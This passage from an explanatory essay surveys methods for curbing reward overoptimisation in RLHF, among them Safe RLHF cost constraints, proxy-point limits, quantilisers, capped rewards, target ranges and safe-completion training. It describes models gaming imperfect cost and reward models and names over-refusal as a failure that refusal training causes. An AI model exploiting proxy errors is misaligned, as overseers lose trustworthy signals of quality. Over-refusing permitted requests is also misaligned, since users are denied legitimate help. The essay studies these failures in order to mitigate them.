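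*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) argues that Safe RLHF does not formally guarantee that the trained model meets even the average limit, and proposes a limit that holds with high probability instead. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes a related method, RAD, that constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of the average. The paper's own method does not change the model's parameters and applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the model generates text. SafeDPO, another descendant of Safe RLHF, solves the constrained problem by training directly on preference data. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends Safe RLHF to models that handle images as well as text, with the same rule for updating the multiplier. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) starts from the same constrained problem but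 returns to a fixed penalty.

A more basic objection applies to all of them. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that constraints only shift the difficulty from specifying the right reward to specifying the right constraints. In Safe RLHF, for example, the cost model is itself a proxy for harm, and in the later rounds it classified only about 85 per cent of test answers correctly as safe or unsafe. A model trained to lower its cost can learn to exploit those mistakes.

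The objection is right that limits move the difficulty elsewhere, but it may be easier to handle there. Optimisation pressure on the cost model eases once the model is within the limit, whereas pressure on a maximised reward model continues until training ends. Developers still have to anticipate which harms to constrain, but that is a much smaller task than describing everything that makes an answer good.

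Constraints can also apply to the reward itself. Moskovitz and colleagues proposed such a method in 2023, and *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reimplements it with a single reward model. Developers first do several training runs without a KL penalty to find the proxy point, which is the proxy score at which the gold score stops improving, and take the most cautious estimate of it. A further run uses that estimate as a constraint, so training raises the reward only to that point while keeping the model as close as possible to the reference model.

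This method measures the breaking point, so nobody has to predict where it is. But it needs a gold model or a lot of human judgement, plus several training runs done only to overshoot. A new reward model or a different mix of prompts could also move the breaking point.

### Enough is enough

A proxy point is one kind of bounded goal, in which more stops being better at some level. Laidlaw and colleagues mention another approach, the quantiliser, which Taylor proposed in 2016. A quantiliser picks at random from the top-scoring fraction $q$ of what the reference model would produce, whereas a maximiser picks the option with the highest score. With $q$ at 10 per cent, for example, a language model might write a thousand drafts, and software would rank them and choose one of the best hundred at random.

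The appeal is a guarantee that requires no knowledge of the reward model's errors. Choosing from the top fraction $q$ can't make any output more than $1/q$ times as probable as it was, so

$$\text{expected harm} \le \frac{1}{q} \times \text{expected harm of the reference model}$$

If the reference model writes a dangerous answer once in 100,000 replies, a quantiliser with $q$ at 1 per cent writes one at most once in a thousand. Best-of-100 sampling has the same ceiling, but it always picks the reply with the highest score, where a freak error is most likely. Reinforcement learning has no such ceiling unless developers add one.

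The guarantee is weak if the reference model is itself harmful, and a hundredfold increase may be too much if the harm is grave. It also weakens quickly for agents. An agent that picks from the better half of its options at each of twenty steps could make a particular sequence of actions about a million times as probable. A ceiling on harm doesn't ensure any benefit either, since heavy-tailed errors can still cancel the gain in quality when $q$ is very small. The quantiliser also deliberately gives up the best drafts, and it can't find anything that the reference model wouldn't write.

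A target range bounds the quantity itself. The score is highest while the quantity stays between two values and falls on either side:

$$\text{score}(x) = \begin{cases} -(a - x)^2 & \text{if } x < a \\ 0 & \text{if } a \le x \le b \\ -(x - b)^2 & \text{if } x > b \end{cases}$$

A developer could set a target range for the average length of an answer, the saturation of an image or the number of jokes in a conversation. Once the quantity is in the range, increasing it earns no extra reward, so there is no incentive to sacrifice other qualities for more of it. The goblins might have been less of a nuisance if OpenAI's reward for playfulness had levelled off after the first joke.

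Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart, but that bounding only the *average* reward can make matters worse when developers combine it with a KL penalty. A model can then reach the bound with one extremely high-scoring reply in a million, and keep the KL penalty small by leaving everything else unchanged. If developers cap each reply's score at 10 instead, one reply in a million can add at most 0.00001 to the average.

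Caps can also misrepresent the goal. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent whose profits depend on rare, enormous gains and losses. If its developers clip the reward, the agent may be penalized no more for bankruptcy than for a bad day. A range also has to suit the request. An image generator tuned to make between 40 and 60 per cent of the people it draws women would produce a reasonable set of doctors, but it would wrongly include women in a set of popes.

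### Scoring the answer instead of the refusal

OpenAI's safe-completion training improves the objective, whereas all of the limits above restrain a flawed one. Ordinary refusal training teaches a model to judge whether a request is harmful, then either comply fully or refuse. That works badly for dual-use requests, where the same question could come from a student or a saboteur. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes training that evaluates the model's output instead of the user's request. The model first learns from examples of reasoning about OpenAI's written policies. Reinforcement learning then penalises unsafe outputs in proportion to their severity and rewards helpfulness, which can be direct (doing what the user asked) or indirect (offering a safe alternative).

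Suppose a model is tuned with a reward of helpfulness minus severity, and somebody asks it how to open a lock without the key.

| Reply | Helpfulness | Severity | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| How locks work in general, and how to find a locksmith | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Full instructions for a particular lock | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

A model trained only to comply or refuse would have to choose between the first and last replies. Here the middle reply scores highest. Refusal gets no credit in itself, so refusing more often no longer raises the score unless the alternative is worse.

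OpenAI, which developed the safe-completion method, reports that models trained with it were safer on dual-use prompts and much more helpful, and that their failures were less severe. It found this in controlled experiments and in a comparison of GPT-5 with the older o3. The controlled experiments are better evidence because GPT-5 and o3 differ in many other ways.

The approach depends on a judge that can recognise how dangerous an answer is, which is harder than recognising a refusal. Partial answers are especially hard to judge, because a user might combine several that look harmless. In the example, the result also depends on how severity is weighed against helpfulness. If the judge rated the severity of the full instructions at 0.3, they would score 0.7 and beat the safe alternative. A constraint like the one in Safe RLHF could prevent helpfulness from offsetting harm in this way, as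 long as it applied to each answer and not just to the average.

*ALTSTEER* (2026) takes a more cautious approach, keeping the boundary between requests a model should answer and those it should refuse, but changing refusals so that the model explains itself and suggests something constructive. The model would still refuse harmless requests that fall on the wrong side of the boundary, though its refusals would be more useful to the user.

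Anthropic also tried to improve the objective when it revised the principles for Constitutional AI. The context checks that kept image generators from varying how they depicted popes had the same purpose. Those checks are the most direct remedy for a badly scoped instruction, which the other methods mostly do not address. A stronger penalty or a shorter training run could have reduced Gemini's false pictures only by also reducing its useful variety.

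| Method | Failure it addresses | What developers need | Main cost or gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | Overoptimisation with light-tailed errors | A suitable $\beta$ | Rare, huge errors can get through |
| $\chi^2$ penalty on states visited | Harm that builds up over many steps, and rare extreme outputs | An estimate of how well proxy and goal correlate | Hard to compute, and may give up most of the possible gain |
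| Early stopping | Quality that peaks and then falls | A bound on the angle, or repeated human checks | Lost 10 to 44 per cent of reward in simulations |
| Constraint on expected harm | One goal crowding out another | A reliable cost model and a threshold | An acceptable average can hide harmful answers |
| Constraint at the proxy point | Overoptimisation of a reward model | A gold standard and several trial runs | The point may move |
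| Quantiliser | Rare, extreme outputs | A reference model that is seldom harmful | Gives up the best outputs, and weakens over many steps |
| Target range | Too much of a useful quality | The right range | The range may not suit every request |
| Safe-completion training | Over-refusal caused by rewarding refusal | A good judge of severity | Partial answers may still help an attacker |
| Check on context | Badly scoped instructions | Facts about what the request already fixes | Mistakes about which requests are exempt |
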